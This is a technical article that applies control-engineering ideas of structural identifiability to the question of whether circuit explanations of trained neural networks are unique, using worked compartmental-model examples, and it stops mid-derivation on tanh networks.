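# Structural identifiability and circuit explanations of trained neural networks: when is a unique account possible?

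## What does it mean to ask whether a circuit explanation is unique?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does by examining the computation inside it. The explanation is usually a circuit, a part of the network that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Structural identifiability is an older idea from control engineering and mathematical biology. Bellman and Åström (1970) introduced it in *On Structural Identifiability* to ask how far input-output measurements can reveal a system's internal structure, and which experiments would determine its internal couplings uniquely. Both subjects bear on whether a circuit explanation is unique, that is, whether a different circuit could have passed the same tests.

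### Networks and transformers

A neural network is a function built from many simple operations, mostly matrix multiplications. It can be drawn as a computation graph, where each node computes a number or list of numbers and each edge carries a result to a later node. The entries of the matrices are the network's weights, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on a large set of examples. Nobody chooses the final weights by hand, so the people who train a network do not know in advance how it will do its task.

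The plainest common design is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. It multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

Each coordinate of the middle list is a neuron, and the value it takes on a given input is its activation. The constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ also come from training, and "the weights" usually includes them. The network's behaviour is its input-output function, either on all inputs or on the inputs of one task. Two networks can agree on every input of one task and disagree on others, so it matters which is meant.

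Language models use a larger design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, the token embedding. From there on the model keeps one running vector per token position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Layers never overwrite the stream; they add to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, layer $\ell$ performs two additions:

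$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, the stream is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers have added. A final matrix turns it into one score, or logit, for each possible next token.

The MLP block in each layer works on every position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and it does so through several heads that run in parallel. For a position $i$, a head scores each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the stream vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then adds to the stream at position $i$ the vector

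$$W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j.$$

In an attention head, one pair of matrices determines where the head takes information from, and the other determines what it passes on. Because the outputs of the heads in a layer are added together, a researcher can study a single head's contribution.

Transformers also rescale the stream before each block, which is called normalisation. Elhage and colleagues omit this step from their equations, arguing that it can be merged into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling. This is convenient for tracing circuits, but the variable scaling needs more careful treatment in a theorem about exact equality between functions.

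### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a subgraph of a network's computation graph. Its nodes may be attention heads, MLP blocks, single neurons, or features. Features are directions or other structures in activation space that correspond to some concept. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit has 26 attention heads that together detect the repeated name, suppress attention to it, and copy the remaining name to the output.

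A subgraph computes something only once researchers have decided what the rest of the network does. They make this choice by ablation, overwriting the activations of the nodes outside the circuit. Zero ablation replaces them with zeros. Wang and colleagues found it noisy and point out that zero is arbitrary, since later nodes may rely on the average activation as if it were a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what stays the same. Resampling uses the value from some other input. In activation patching, the experimenter takes the value from an input chosen for a purpose, such as the same sentence with different names, and observes how the output changes.

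The choice among these matters because whether a neuron belongs in an explanation can depend on which intervention is used as the test. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons with a strong effect on the answer. Zeroing them cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their activations barely changed from question to question (a typical deviation of 0.12, against a typical size of 2.53), so zeroing had removed a near-constant signal that the answer depended on, and there was no sign that it had removed information about particular capitals.

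Ablation can also change the mechanism being studied. GPT-2 small contains "backup" heads that copy the name to the output only when the regular copying heads are ablated. A circuit meant to predict the effects of ablation would have to include these backup heads, though a circuit for the intact model could omit them.

Having fixed an intervention, one can score the result. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define the circuit error as the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree:

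$$1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}[S(x) = g(x)],$$

where $S$ is the function the circuit computes, $g$ the network's function and $X$ the chosen set of inputs. An error of zero means perfect agreement on $X$ and carries no guarantee about other inputs. Wang and colleagues asked for more than agreement: a circuit should also contain all the nodes that the model uses for the task (completeness) and none that are irrelevant (minimality). Their own circuit fell short on the hardest versions of these tests.

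### Structural identifiability

The engineer's notion starts from a set $\Theta$ of allowed parameter settings and a map $\Phi$ that sends each setting $\theta$ to the behaviour it produces. The model class is structurally identifiable if $\Phi$ is injective:

$$\Phi(\theta) = \Phi(\theta') \;\Longrightarrow\; \theta = \theta'.$$

The data here are ideal, without noise or gaps, so more data of the same kind could not repair a failure. The set of all settings that produce a given behaviour is a fibre of the map, and injectivity means that every fibre has a single member. Engineers mostly apply the definition to differential equations, where the unknowns usually include the system's starting state as well as its parameters (Alsammani, 2026, *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*). A transformer that computes its output afresh from the whole text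 has no hidden starting state, so its only unknowns are its parameters.

The smallest useful example is a network with two weights in a row:

$$y = b \cdot a \cdot x.$$

Perfect data determine only the slope of the line. If the slope is 6, then $(a,b)$ could be any point on the hyperbola $ab = 6$, such as $(2,3)$, $(1,6)$ or $(-2,-3)$. This hyperbola is the fibre. We can move along it by multiplying $a$ by any nonzero number $t$ and dividing $b$ by $t$. A change of parameters like this, which leaves the function unchanged, is a symmetry, and finding one that alters a parameter proves that the parameter is not globally identifiable. The data do, however, determine the product $ab$. Alsammani gives the same example as a differential equation whose rate is a product $pq$, and concludes that in general a model with unidentifiable parameters can still have identifiable combinations of them.

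Attention heads contain this example in matrix form. The formula above involves $W_O$ and $W_V$ only through their product, so replacing $W_V$ by $TW_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O T^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $T$ of the right size, changes nothing downstream. In the simplified transformer of Elhage and colleagues, which has no normalisation, one can also rotate the whole residual stream without changing the model's behaviour, provided one rotates every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match. An explanation that gives a meaning to "coordinate 17 of the stream" therefore needs some further reason to prefer that coordinate system.

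Small changes to the two-weight network bring out the different strengths of identifiability.

- Suppose the class allows only networks with $a = 1$. The slope then gives $b$ outright, whatever its value, and $b$ is *globally* identifiable.
- Suppose instead that the two weights must be equal, so that $y = a^2x$. A slope of 4 leaves the candidates 2 and −2. Near 2 there is no rival, so $a$ is *locally* identifiable but not globally. *Algebraic Problems in Structural Equation Modeling* (2016) describes the local case as the one where a typical fibre is a discrete set of points, in contrast to a curve like the hyperbola.
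- Suppose both weights are free again, but the experimenter can also record the middle value $ax$. This reveals $a$, and dividing the slope by $a$ reveals $b$, unless $a$ happens to be zero, in which case no signal ever reaches the second weight and $b$ could be anything. The parameters are *generically* identifiable: unique for all settings outside a set of measure zero, here the line $a = 0$ in the plane of possible weights.

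Definitions of generic identifiability differ slightly. Alsammani defines both global and local identifiability as holding "for almost every" parameter setting, whereas *Parameter Identifiability of Linear-Compartmental Mammillary Models* (2025) requires uniqueness on an open, dense set of parameters. The difference rarely matters for models made of polynomials and their ratios, because the exceptions lie in the solution set of some polynomial equation, which is negligible under both definitions. The exceptions are harder to dismiss for trained networks, because training does not draw parameters at random and some methods deliberately push weights to exactly zero.

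All three variants began with the same formula, but the verdict changed depending on the class of models or the set of measurements. So a claim of identifiability is incomplete until it names both. Engineers have systematic tests for such claims. They treat practical identifiability as a separate question, which is whether the finite, noisy data from a real experiment can determine an unknown that perfect data would determine.

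### Three different unknowns

"Is the inside of this network unique?" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The unknown may be the weights. In that case the architecture is given, the data are the network's behaviour, and the question is whether a different setting of the weights would produce the same behaviour. This is the engineer's problem above, with a neural network in place of the differential equation.

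The unknowns may instead be the functions that the components compute. In a chain $y = f_2(f_1(x))$ with both functions unknown, behaviour determines only the composite, because applying any invertible function $g$ after $f_1$ and undoing it before $f_2$ gives the same outputs. Internal experiments can remove this freedom. Recording the value between the two components reveals $f_1$, and it reveals $f_2$ on the values that $f_1$ produces. To learn what $f_2$ does on other values, the experimenter has to inject them at that point. The formal definition carries over with functions in place of numbers. In *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps* (2026), an unknown function is globally identifiable if any two choices of the unknowns that give the same outputs must agree on that function. It is locally identifiable if this holds among functions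 that differ from it by less than some small amount everywhere.

The last possibility is that the whole network is known, including its weights, and the unknown is the reduced account, meaning the circuit and the algorithm or features that the researcher reads into it. For example, a network might compute $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = 5x$ and output "yes" when $h_1 + h_2$ is positive. If either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone is deleted, the output is still "yes" exactly when $x$ is positive. Two different circuits therefore have a circuit error of zero, even though all of the network's weights are known.

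Méloux and colleagues extended the term "identifiability" to circuit explanations. They divide an explanation into the *what*, an algorithm, and the *where*, its location in the network. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of validity standards. Two explanations count as rivals only when they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, so a coarse description and a detailed one do not conflict. In networks small enough to check every candidate, they found that neither the *what* nor the *where* was unique by this definition.

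Some differences between reduced accounts are harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats a circuit as a causal model, a set of hidden variables that each depend on earlier ones. It notes that changing the basis used to express a hidden variable, and adjusting the functions around it to match, produces a different but equally faithful model. This is like switching from centimetres to inches, and a sensible definition of uniqueness would ignore it. The two circuits through $h_1$ and $h_2$ are not related by such a change, because cutting $h_1$ destroys one and leaves the other intact.

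### What the engineer lacks and the researcher has

Engineers usually cannot see inside the system they are modelling. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) describes the extreme case, black-box identification, in which they have only measured data to build a model from. An interpretability researcher normally starts with much more. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists the weights, the architecture, exact observations, perfectly repeatable experiments, and the ability to intervene at any point. The researcher still lacks an understanding of how the network works. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) deliberately created a similar situation by applying the data-analysis methods of neuroscience to a classical microprocessor, a device that people already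 understood and on which the researchers could perform any experiment they liked.

This is why a theorem about the weights does not settle whether a circuit is unique. With suitable restrictions, the network with $h_1$ and $h_2$ could belong to a class in which behaviour fixes the weights completely, and it would still have two circuits. If many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, a researcher can still study the network's actual weights, because she has them and does not need to infer them. Results about weights matter more directly to an outsider who can only query a model. They also help everyone in a more limited way, because the symmetries they uncover show which details of a weight file depend only on the choice of coordinates.

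Uniqueness is a different question for circuits than for weights. For weights, the question is whether a map is injective. For circuits, we start with one known network, a class of candidate accounts and a set of tests, and ask whether exactly one candidate passes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a unique target, an idealised explanation in terms of the structures the network has learned. They call an account faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations layer by layer. Many circuits can still have zero circuit error, because matching outputs is a much weaker requirement than matching activations. The harder question is how far the requirement can be tightened. An account that reproduced every activation exactly would usually be about as detailed as the network itself, but a reduced account has to leave something out, and rival accounts can differ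 in what they omit.

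## How do control engineers test whether a model's internals can be recovered?

Bellman and Åström particularly emphasized compartmental models, which are still the simplest illustration of the engineers' tests. A compartmental model describes material, such as a drug, moving between a few well-mixed stores. Each flow between stores has a rate, and some stores leak to the outside. The experimenter can usually inject material into one store and measure the amount in one store, but wants to know the rates of all the flows. Jacquez and Greif place identifiability within a larger inverse problem, which also includes estimating the parameter values. Identifiability comes first because engineers can test it on the equations alone, before collecting data.

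### Matching transfer-function coefficients

Suppose a drug moves between the blood (compartment 1) and some tissue (compartment 2). It passes from blood to tissue at rate $k_{21}$ and back at rate $k_{12}$. It leaves the body from the blood at rate $k_{01}$ and from the tissue at rate $k_{02}$. In each subscript the destination comes first, and 0 stands for the outside. The experimenter injects the drug into the blood at a rate $u(t)$ of her choosing and records $y$, the amount in the blood:

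$$\dot x_1 = -(k_{01}+k_{21})x_1 + k_{12}x_2 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = k_{21}x_1 - (k_{02}+k_{12})x_2, \qquad y = x_1.$$

A dot means a rate of change over time. Nobody measures $x_2$, and both compartments start empty.

Because the equations are linear, the Laplace transform turns them into ordinary algebra. It replaces each function of time with a function of a new variable $s$, and differentiation becomes multiplication by $s$. The tissue equation then gives $X_2 = k_{21}X_1/(s+k_{02}+k_{12})$. Substituting this into the blood equation and solving for the ratio of output to input gives the transfer function:

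$$G(s) = \frac{s + k_{02} + k_{12}}{s^2 + (k_{01}+k_{21}+k_{02}+k_{12})\,s + (k_{01}+k_{21})(k_{02}+k_{12}) - k_{12}k_{21}}.$$

Perfect data determine $G$ and nothing beyond it. Once we have cancelled any common factor and scaled the denominator to begin with a coefficient of one, the remaining coefficients are unique. So two settings of the rates behave identically exactly when their coefficients match. Here there are three coefficients and four unknown rates. From the coefficients we can work out

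$$a = k_{01}+k_{21}, \qquad d = k_{02}+k_{12}, \qquad p = k_{12}k_{21},$$

which are the total rate of loss from the blood, the total rate of loss from the tissue, and the product of the exchange rates.

The rates $(k_{01},k_{21},k_{12},k_{02}) = (1,2,3,0)$, where only the blood leaks, give $a=3$, $d=3$ and $p=6$, so the transfer function is $(s+3)/(s^2+6s+3)$. The rates $(0,3,2,1)$, where only the tissue leaks, give the same $a$, $d$ and $p$ and therefore the same transfer function. Leaving $k_{21}$ free and solving for the other rates gives the whole fibre: $k_{12}=6/k_{21}$, $k_{01}=3-k_{21}$ and $k_{02}=3-6/k_{21}$. Rates cannot be negative, so $k_{21}$ must lie between 2 and 3.

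| Leak from blood, $k_{01}$ | Blood to tissue, $k_{21}$ | Tissue to blood, $k_{12}$ | Leak from tissue, $k_{02}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The fibre, the set of parameter settings that produce the same blood measurements, ranges from one where the body clears all of the drug from the blood to one where it clears all of it from the tissue. A pharmacologist who measures only the blood cannot tell which is true, whatever the schedule of injections. Walter and Lecourtier (1982), in *Global approaches to identifiability testing for linear and nonlinear state space models*, made the general point that when several parameter settings give the same behaviour, it is questionable to interpret any one of them.

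The experimenter can still answer some structural questions from the data. The constant term in the denominator expands to $k_{01}k_{02}+k_{01}k_{12}+k_{02}k_{21}$. If the drug moves both ways between the compartments, this term is zero only when neither compartment leaks. A nonzero term therefore shows that there is a leak, but not which compartment it is in.

She can also rewrite the model so that only recoverable quantities appear in it. Let $z = k_{12}x_2$, the flow of drug from the tissue back into the blood. Then

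$$\dot x_1 = -a x_1 + z + u, \qquad \dot z = p\,x_1 - d\,z, \qquad y = x_1.$$

This model behaves the same way and has three globally identifiable parameters. *Algorithm to find new identifiable reparametrizations of parametric rational ODE models* (2023) proves that every linear model can be rewritten in this way. In this case, however, the unique account no longer has separate terms for the leaks, which may have been what the pharmacologist wanted to know.

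### Matching Taylor coefficients

Transfer functions of this kind exist only for linear systems. *Structural Identifiability of Systems Biology Models* (Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto, 2011) compares the main tests that also apply to nonlinear systems. One conceptually simple test uses a Taylor series. If the output is an analytic function of time, its value and derivatives at time zero determine the whole curve. Engineers write these in terms of the unknown parameters and check whether the resulting equations have a single solution.

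In the example, inject one unit of the drug at time zero and nothing afterwards. Then $y(0)=1$, and differentiating the equations repeatedly gives

$$\dot y(0) = -a, \qquad \ddot y(0) = a^2 + p, \qquad \dddot y(0) = -(a^3 + 2ap + dp).$$

These yield $a$, then $p$, then $d$. The derivatives are −3, 15 and −81 for both single-leak settings. Higher derivatives add no information, because after the injection the output obeys $\ddot y = -6\dot y - 3y$, so each derivative follows from the two before it.

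Nonlinear models generally have no such stopping rule, which Chis and colleagues consider perhaps the method's main disadvantage. If the first ten derivatives do not determine a parameter, the eleventh might. A related method, the generating series, expands the output in terms of the inputs as well as time. It usually leads to simpler expressions but has the same problem.

Chis and colleagues organise the algebra in a table with one column per parameter and one row per series coefficient, and mark which parameters each coefficient depends on. An empty column means the parameter may be unidentifiable, but having no empty columns doesn't guarantee that every parameter is identifiable. In the two-compartment model, every column has a mark, but the coefficients depend on only three independent combinations of the four rates. To detect this, one has to compute the rank of the matrix of partial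 derivatives, which is three.

### Changing the coordinates of the hidden state

Matching coefficients shows that the leak can move, and the similarity-transformation test shows how. It starts from the general form of a linear state-space model, which also appears with learned matrices as a layer in some sequence-processing networks:

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx.$$

Here $x$ is a list of $n$ hidden state variables. If we describe the same system with new variables $\tilde x = Tx$, where $T$ is any invertible matrix, the matrices become $TAT^{-1}$, $TB$ and $CT^{-1}$, and the input-output behaviour does not change. So without further restrictions the matrices are never unique. We need three definitions to determine whether models with the same input-output behaviour can differ by more than a change of coordinates.

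- A system is *controllable* if some input can steer the state from any value to any other. This holds when the matrix $[B, AB, \dots, A^{n-1}B]$ has rank $n$.
- A system is *observable* if a record of the input and output over some interval determines the state at its start. This holds when the matrix with rows $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ has rank $n$.
- A system is *minimal* if no system with fewer state variables has the same transfer function.

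Rudolf Kalman introduced controllability and observability and showed that a linear system is minimal exactly when it has both properties. He also showed that two minimal systems with the same input-output map differ only by an invertible change of state coordinates.

The argument is short for one input and one output. Two systems with the same behaviour have the same values of $CA^kB$ for every $k$, since these are the derivatives of the response to a unit injection. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the observability matrix and $\mathcal{C}$ the controllability matrix. Every entry of $\mathcal{O}\mathcal{C}$ is one of these shared values, so $\mathcal{O}_1\mathcal{C}_1 = \mathcal{O}_2\mathcal{C}_2$. Minimality makes all four matrices invertible, so we can define $T = \mathcal{O}_2^{-1}\mathcal{O}_1$. Then $TB_1 = B_2$ and $C_2T = C_1$. Inserting $A$ in the middle of each product gives another matrix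 of shared values, so $\mathcal{O}_1A_1\mathcal{C}_1 = \mathcal{O}_2A_2\mathcal{C}_2$ and therefore $TA_1 = A_2T$.

In the two-compartment model, the controllability matrix has determinant $k_{21}$ and the observability matrix has determinant $k_{12}$. The model is therefore minimal whenever the drug moves in both directions. If $k_{21}$ were zero, no drug would reach the tissue, the factor $s+d$ would cancel from the transfer function, and a model of the blood alone would have the same transfer function.

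To turn Kalman's result into a test, one looks for every $T$ that respects the known structure of the model. Travis and Haddock (1981), in *On Structural Identification*, state the criterion: a controllable and observable system is identifiable if and only if it is not equivalent, in this sense, to any other. In the example the injection and the measurement both take place in the blood, so $T$ has to leave $x_1$ alone. The only candidates are $T = \mathrm{diag}(1,\beta)$, which give

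$$TAT^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} -a & k_{12}/\beta \\ \beta k_{21} & -d \end{pmatrix}.$$

Setting $\beta = 3/2$ turns the rates $(1,2,3,0)$ into $(0,3,2,1)$. The blood-leak model and the tissue-leak model therefore differ only in the unit for the amount of drug in the tissue.

Changing the units of the tissue compartment alone changes the wiring of the diagram. The leak from the blood is the amount that leaves the blood minus the amount that arrives in the tissue, so both compartments must use the same unit. Rescaling only the tissue alters that subtraction and moves the leak. A change of coordinates is therefore harmless if the explanation requires only that the hidden variables produce the output. But if those variables are also treated as amounts of a conserved substance, the choice of scale is a substantive claim.

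The freedom to choose $T$ grows quickly with the number of hidden variables, $n$. With one input and one output, the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ hold $n^2+2n$ numbers, and the choice of $T$ accounts for $n^2$ of them. Behaviour fixes the remaining $2n$ combinations. With 100 hidden variables, the matrices hold 10,200 numbers, and only 200 combinations of them can be recovered.

One response is to pick a standard format, known as a canonical form, in which each system has exactly one representative. Glover and Willems (1974), in *Parametrizations of Linear Dynamical Systems*, caution that with several inputs or outputs, one format cannot cover every system, and that as a system approaches the edge of a format's range, some matrix entries become arbitrarily large and nearly cancel others. They recommend overlapping formats instead, so that a system may have several representatives but only one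 within each format. They treat models whose parameters have a physical meaning as a separate case, where identifiability is the main concern. A canonical form makes the parameter values unique by convention, so it gives no evidence about which physical arrangement produced the data.

The test extends to nonlinear systems, where the change of coordinates can be nonlinear. *State Isomorphism Approach to Global Identifiability of Nonlinear Systems* simplifies it for homogeneous systems, for which the change of coordinates must be linear and the problem reduces to algebraic equations. *On the structural identifiability of nonlinear models of ligand binding dynamics* applied both this test and the Taylor-series test to a single-equation model and obtained the same result. The test is harder to apply to larger models. In five of their case studies, Chis and colleagues either could not apply it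 to the model as it stood or could not finish checking the test's controllability condition.

### Eliminating the hidden variables

Differential algebra takes a more direct route and removes whatever the experimenter cannot measure. In the example, the blood equation gives $x_2 = (\dot y + ay - u)/k_{12}$. Substituting this into the tissue equation leaves

$$\ddot y + (a+d)\,\dot y + (ad-p)\,y = \dot u + d\,u.$$

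This equation contains only the input, the output, their derivatives and the parameters. Its coefficients are those of the transfer function, so the result is the same. But elimination also works for nonlinear models if their equations consist of polynomials or ratios of polynomials.

Ljung and Glad built a general test on this in 1994, using a procedure called Ritt's algorithm that differentiates and substitutes until the hidden variables are gone. Bazanella, Gevers and colleagues (2014), in *Identifiability and Excitation of a Class of Rational Systems*, summarise the result. The algorithm looks for an equivalent set of equations in which each parameter $\theta_i$ appears alone and linearly:

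$$p_i(y,\dot y,\dots,u,\dot u,\dots)\,\theta_i = q_i(y,\dot y,\dots,u,\dot u,\dots).$$

The model is globally identifiable if the elimination succeeds and some experiment keeps the polynomials $p_i$ and certain multipliers from the elimination away from zero. For instance, the nonlinear model $\dot y = -\theta y^2 + u$ rearranges to $y^2\theta = u - \dot y$, and dividing by $y^2$ gives $\theta$ at any moment when the output $y$ is not zero.

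Realistic cases are much harder. Bazanella and colleagues worked through a model with three state variables and three parameters, where the polynomial multiplying the parameters had ten terms involving high derivatives. It was difficult to establish whether any experiment would keep that polynomial nonzero. They add that a standard PC often cannot finish the algorithm even for models that look simple. Chis and colleagues tried a model with 20 equations and 22 parameters in which the experimenter measures every state variable. The generating-series software took a few seconds, while DAISY, a program based on differential algebra, took a couple of hours.

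The tests can also appear to contradict one another. Chis and colleagues examined the Goodwin oscillator, a model of enzyme levels that rise and fall under feedback. After rewriting it in polynomial form and assuming that every state variable was measurable, they found it globally identifiable with the series methods but non-identifiable with the DAISY program. The series methods had used the system's starting values and DAISY had not, so they were in effect analysing different experiments. *Testing structural identifiability by a simple scaling method* lists this as a common source of conflicting results, along with confusion between local and global identifiability and the use of random numbers in place of symbols.

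### Persistent excitation

So far we have assumed that the input brings out everything the system can do. Bazanella and colleagues treat this as a separate condition from identifiability. A model is identifiable if some experiment would determine its parameters, and an experiment is informative if it determines them. The parameter $\theta$ in $\dot y = -\theta y^2 + u$ is identifiable, but if the output starts at zero and the experimenter applies no input, the output stays at zero and she learns nothing about $\theta$.

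Chis and colleagues studied a more realistic case, the circadian clock of the plant *Arabidopsis*, which they modelled with light as the input. Under constant light, some parameters were not even locally identifiable. With pulses of light, they could determine several parameters uniquely, but the algebra became too complex for them to settle the rest.

For linear systems there is an exact measure of how rich an input is. Write $u_t$ for the input at step $t$, and form a matrix $H_K$ by placing $K$ copies of the input sequence under one another, each starting one step later than the copy above it. With five inputs and $K=3$, for example,

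$$H_3 = \begin{pmatrix} u_0 & u_1 & u_2 \\ u_1 & u_2 & u_3 \\ u_2 & u_3 & u_4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input is persistently exciting of order $K$ if no row of $H_K$ is a linear combination of the others. A constant input reaches only order one, because shifting it leaves it unchanged. A sine wave reaches order two, and each additional frequency adds two to the order. *A note on input signal generators* (Yang and Lee, 2026) shows that $2K-1$ independent draws from a uniform distribution reach order $K$ with probability one.

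The central theorem, Willems' fundamental lemma, applies to controllable, discrete-time linear systems with $n$ state variables. If the input is persistently exciting of order $n+L$, then every input-output record of length $L$ that the system could produce is a linear combination of length-$L$ segments of the recorded data. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025), in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, proved the converse, that an input must be persistently exciting of that order to guarantee this for every controllable system and every starting state. For any input that falls short, they constructed a system and a starting state for which the guarantee fails.

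That guarantee covers the worst case, and a much lower order is enough if rare failures are acceptable. For systems with one input and one output, Yang and Lee show that order $n+1$ suffices for almost all systems and starting states, whereas the lemma requires $2n+1$ to recover the full behaviour. With two state variables, this reduces the input from a constant plus two sine waves, recorded for at least nine steps, to a constant plus one sine wave, recorded for at least seven. This is another example of the distinction between global and generic uniqueness.

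Richer inputs cannot show where the leak is in the drug model. A rich input is enough to determine the whole transfer function, but both sets of rates produce the same transfer function. As Shakouri and colleagues note, sufficiently rich data identify a system only up to a similarity transformation. Interpretability researchers face both problems, with prompts as the inputs. A narrow set of prompts may fail to separate two accounts of a circuit that a wider set would separate, and other pairs of accounts may agree on every possible prompt.

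### Different wiring, same behaviour

The pharmacologist can make the rates unique by adding an assumption. If she is sure that the tissue does not leak, then $k_{12}=d$, $k_{21}=p/d$ and $k_{01}=a-p/d$, which gives 3, 2 and 1 in the example. If she is instead sure that the blood does not leak, then $k_{21}=a$, $k_{12}=p/a$ and $k_{02}=d-p/a$, which gives the same three values for different rates. Each assumption makes every rate identifiable, and each resulting model fits the data perfectly. If she considered only one assumption, she would find a single answer and nothing to indicate that another model fits equally well.

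This does not depend on the numbers chosen. Any positive rates in the blood-leak model have a counterpart in the tissue-leak model:

$$k_{21}' = k_{01}+k_{21}, \qquad k_{12}' = \frac{k_{12}k_{21}}{k_{01}+k_{21}}, \qquad k_{02}' = \frac{k_{01}k_{12}}{k_{01}+k_{21}}.$$

Engineers call two models with different structures indistinguishable when they can produce the same input-output behavior. *On the structural output distinguishability of parametric models* (Walter, Lecourtier and Happel, 1984) extended output distinguishability to models with different structures and examined how it relates to structural identifiability. *Graph-based sufficient conditions for indistinguishability of linear compartmental models* (Bortner and Meshkat, 2023) uses a definition that requires every parameter setting of one model to have a match in the other, and vice versa. Structural identifiability compares settings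 within one wiring diagram, so a model can pass that test and still be indistinguishable from a model with a different diagram.

Adding a sensor in the tissue makes all four rates unique without any assumption about leaks, as long as some drug reaches the tissue. The transfer function from the injection to the tissue is $k_{21}$ divided by the same denominator as before. It is $2/(s^2+6s+3)$ for the blood-leak rates and $3/(s^2+6s+3)$ for the tissue-leak rates, so the tissue always holds 1.5 times as much drug in the second case. In general, this measurement determines $k_{21}$, and the other rates are then $k_{12}=p/k_{21}$, $k_{01}=a-k_{21}$ and $k_{02}=d-k_{12}$.

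We need to keep the sensor in the blood when we add the new one. If we observe only the tissue, the rates $(1,2,3,0)$ and $(0,2,2.5,1.5)$ both give $2/(s^2+6s+3)$, so the leak could again be in either the blood or the tissue. Even if we know that only the blood leaks, $(3,2,1,0)$ fits as well as $(1,2,3,0)$.

Measurements of the tissue alone can sometimes distinguish the two single-leak wirings if the rates must be real and positive, although Bortner and Meshkat present the wirings as indistinguishable. The tissue-leak rates $(0,10,1,1)$ give $10/(s^2+12s+10)$. To reproduce this, the blood-leak model would need $k_{01}$ and $k_{12}$ to add to 2 and multiply to 10, which is impossible for real numbers. So after matching the form of two equations, one also has to check that the matching parameters are permissible. Two structures can agree for some settings and differ for others, and Tantau,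 Perner and Wielitzka (2020) point out in *Model Selection for Servo Control Systems* that such a pair is strictly neither distinguishable nor indistinguishable.

Longer chains allow larger differences in wiring. Bortner and Meshkat consider three compartments in a row, with the input at the start and the measurement at the end. A leak from compartment 1 gives

$$\dddot y + (k_{01}+k_{21}+k_{32})\,\ddot y + (k_{01}+k_{21})k_{32}\,\dot y = k_{21}k_{32}\,u.$$

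Now remove the leak and add an arrow from compartment 3 back to compartment 2. The equation becomes

$$\dddot y + (k_{23}+k_{32}+k_{21})\,\ddot y + (k_{23}+k_{32})k_{21}\,\dot y = k_{32}k_{21}\,u,$$

which is the same equation with the parameters renamed. One system loses material and the other recirculates it, yet the measurements cannot tell them apart. Bortner and Meshkat prove that in a chain of any length the leak can sit at any compartment except the last, and that a return arrow at the end of the chain can take its place. *Graph-Based Proofs of Indistinguishability of Linear Compartmental Models* (2024) derives the result about the return arrow by counting certain subgraphs of the diagram.

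Behaviour still constrains the diagram. Bortner and Meshkat list four properties, due to Godfrey and Chapman, that indistinguishable compartmental models must share:

- the length of the shortest path from an input to an output;
- the number of compartments with a path to a given output;
- the number of compartments that an input can reach;
- the number of traps, meaning compartments or groups of compartments that material can never leave.

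The last of these rules explains why the leak cannot move to the end of the chain. The final compartment is a trap only if it has no leak. The rules are necessary but not sufficient for equivalence, so they can rule out an equivalence but not prove one.

Indistinguishable structures matter most when a computer chooses the model. Tantau and colleagues automatically modelled motor-driven machines, such as warehouse stacker cranes, as chains of masses joined by springs and dampers. Their search covered 120 candidate models with up to four masses. It discarded those whose parameters could not be determined from the data, then chose the one that best fit unseen data. They warn that such a search returns a single model even when others could be equally true, which can lead to false interpretations of the machine's inner structure. They therefore analysed distinguishability separately, using the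 equations, and could determine whether the models were distinguishable for almost all the combinations they considered.

An automated search for circuits carries the same risk, and indistinguishable structures are the closest classical counterpart of two circuits that both reproduce a network's behaviour. But the classical remedy of adding a sensor does not carry over directly. If the drug leaves the body from only one compartment, one of the two single-leak diagrams is false, and a sensor in the tissue will show which. In the small network from earlier, where either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone gives the right answer, both paths exist, and the researcher has already recorded every internal value.

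## Does a network's input-output function fix its weights?

The compartmental models left so much undetermined mainly because they were linear. Neural networks apply a nonlinear function between their matrices, and many choices of that function remove almost all of this ambiguity.

The two-weight network $y = b \cdot a \cdot x$ from earlier shows why. Put tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, between the two weights:

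$$y = b\tanh(ax) = ab\,x - \tfrac{1}{3}a^3b\,x^3 + \dots$$

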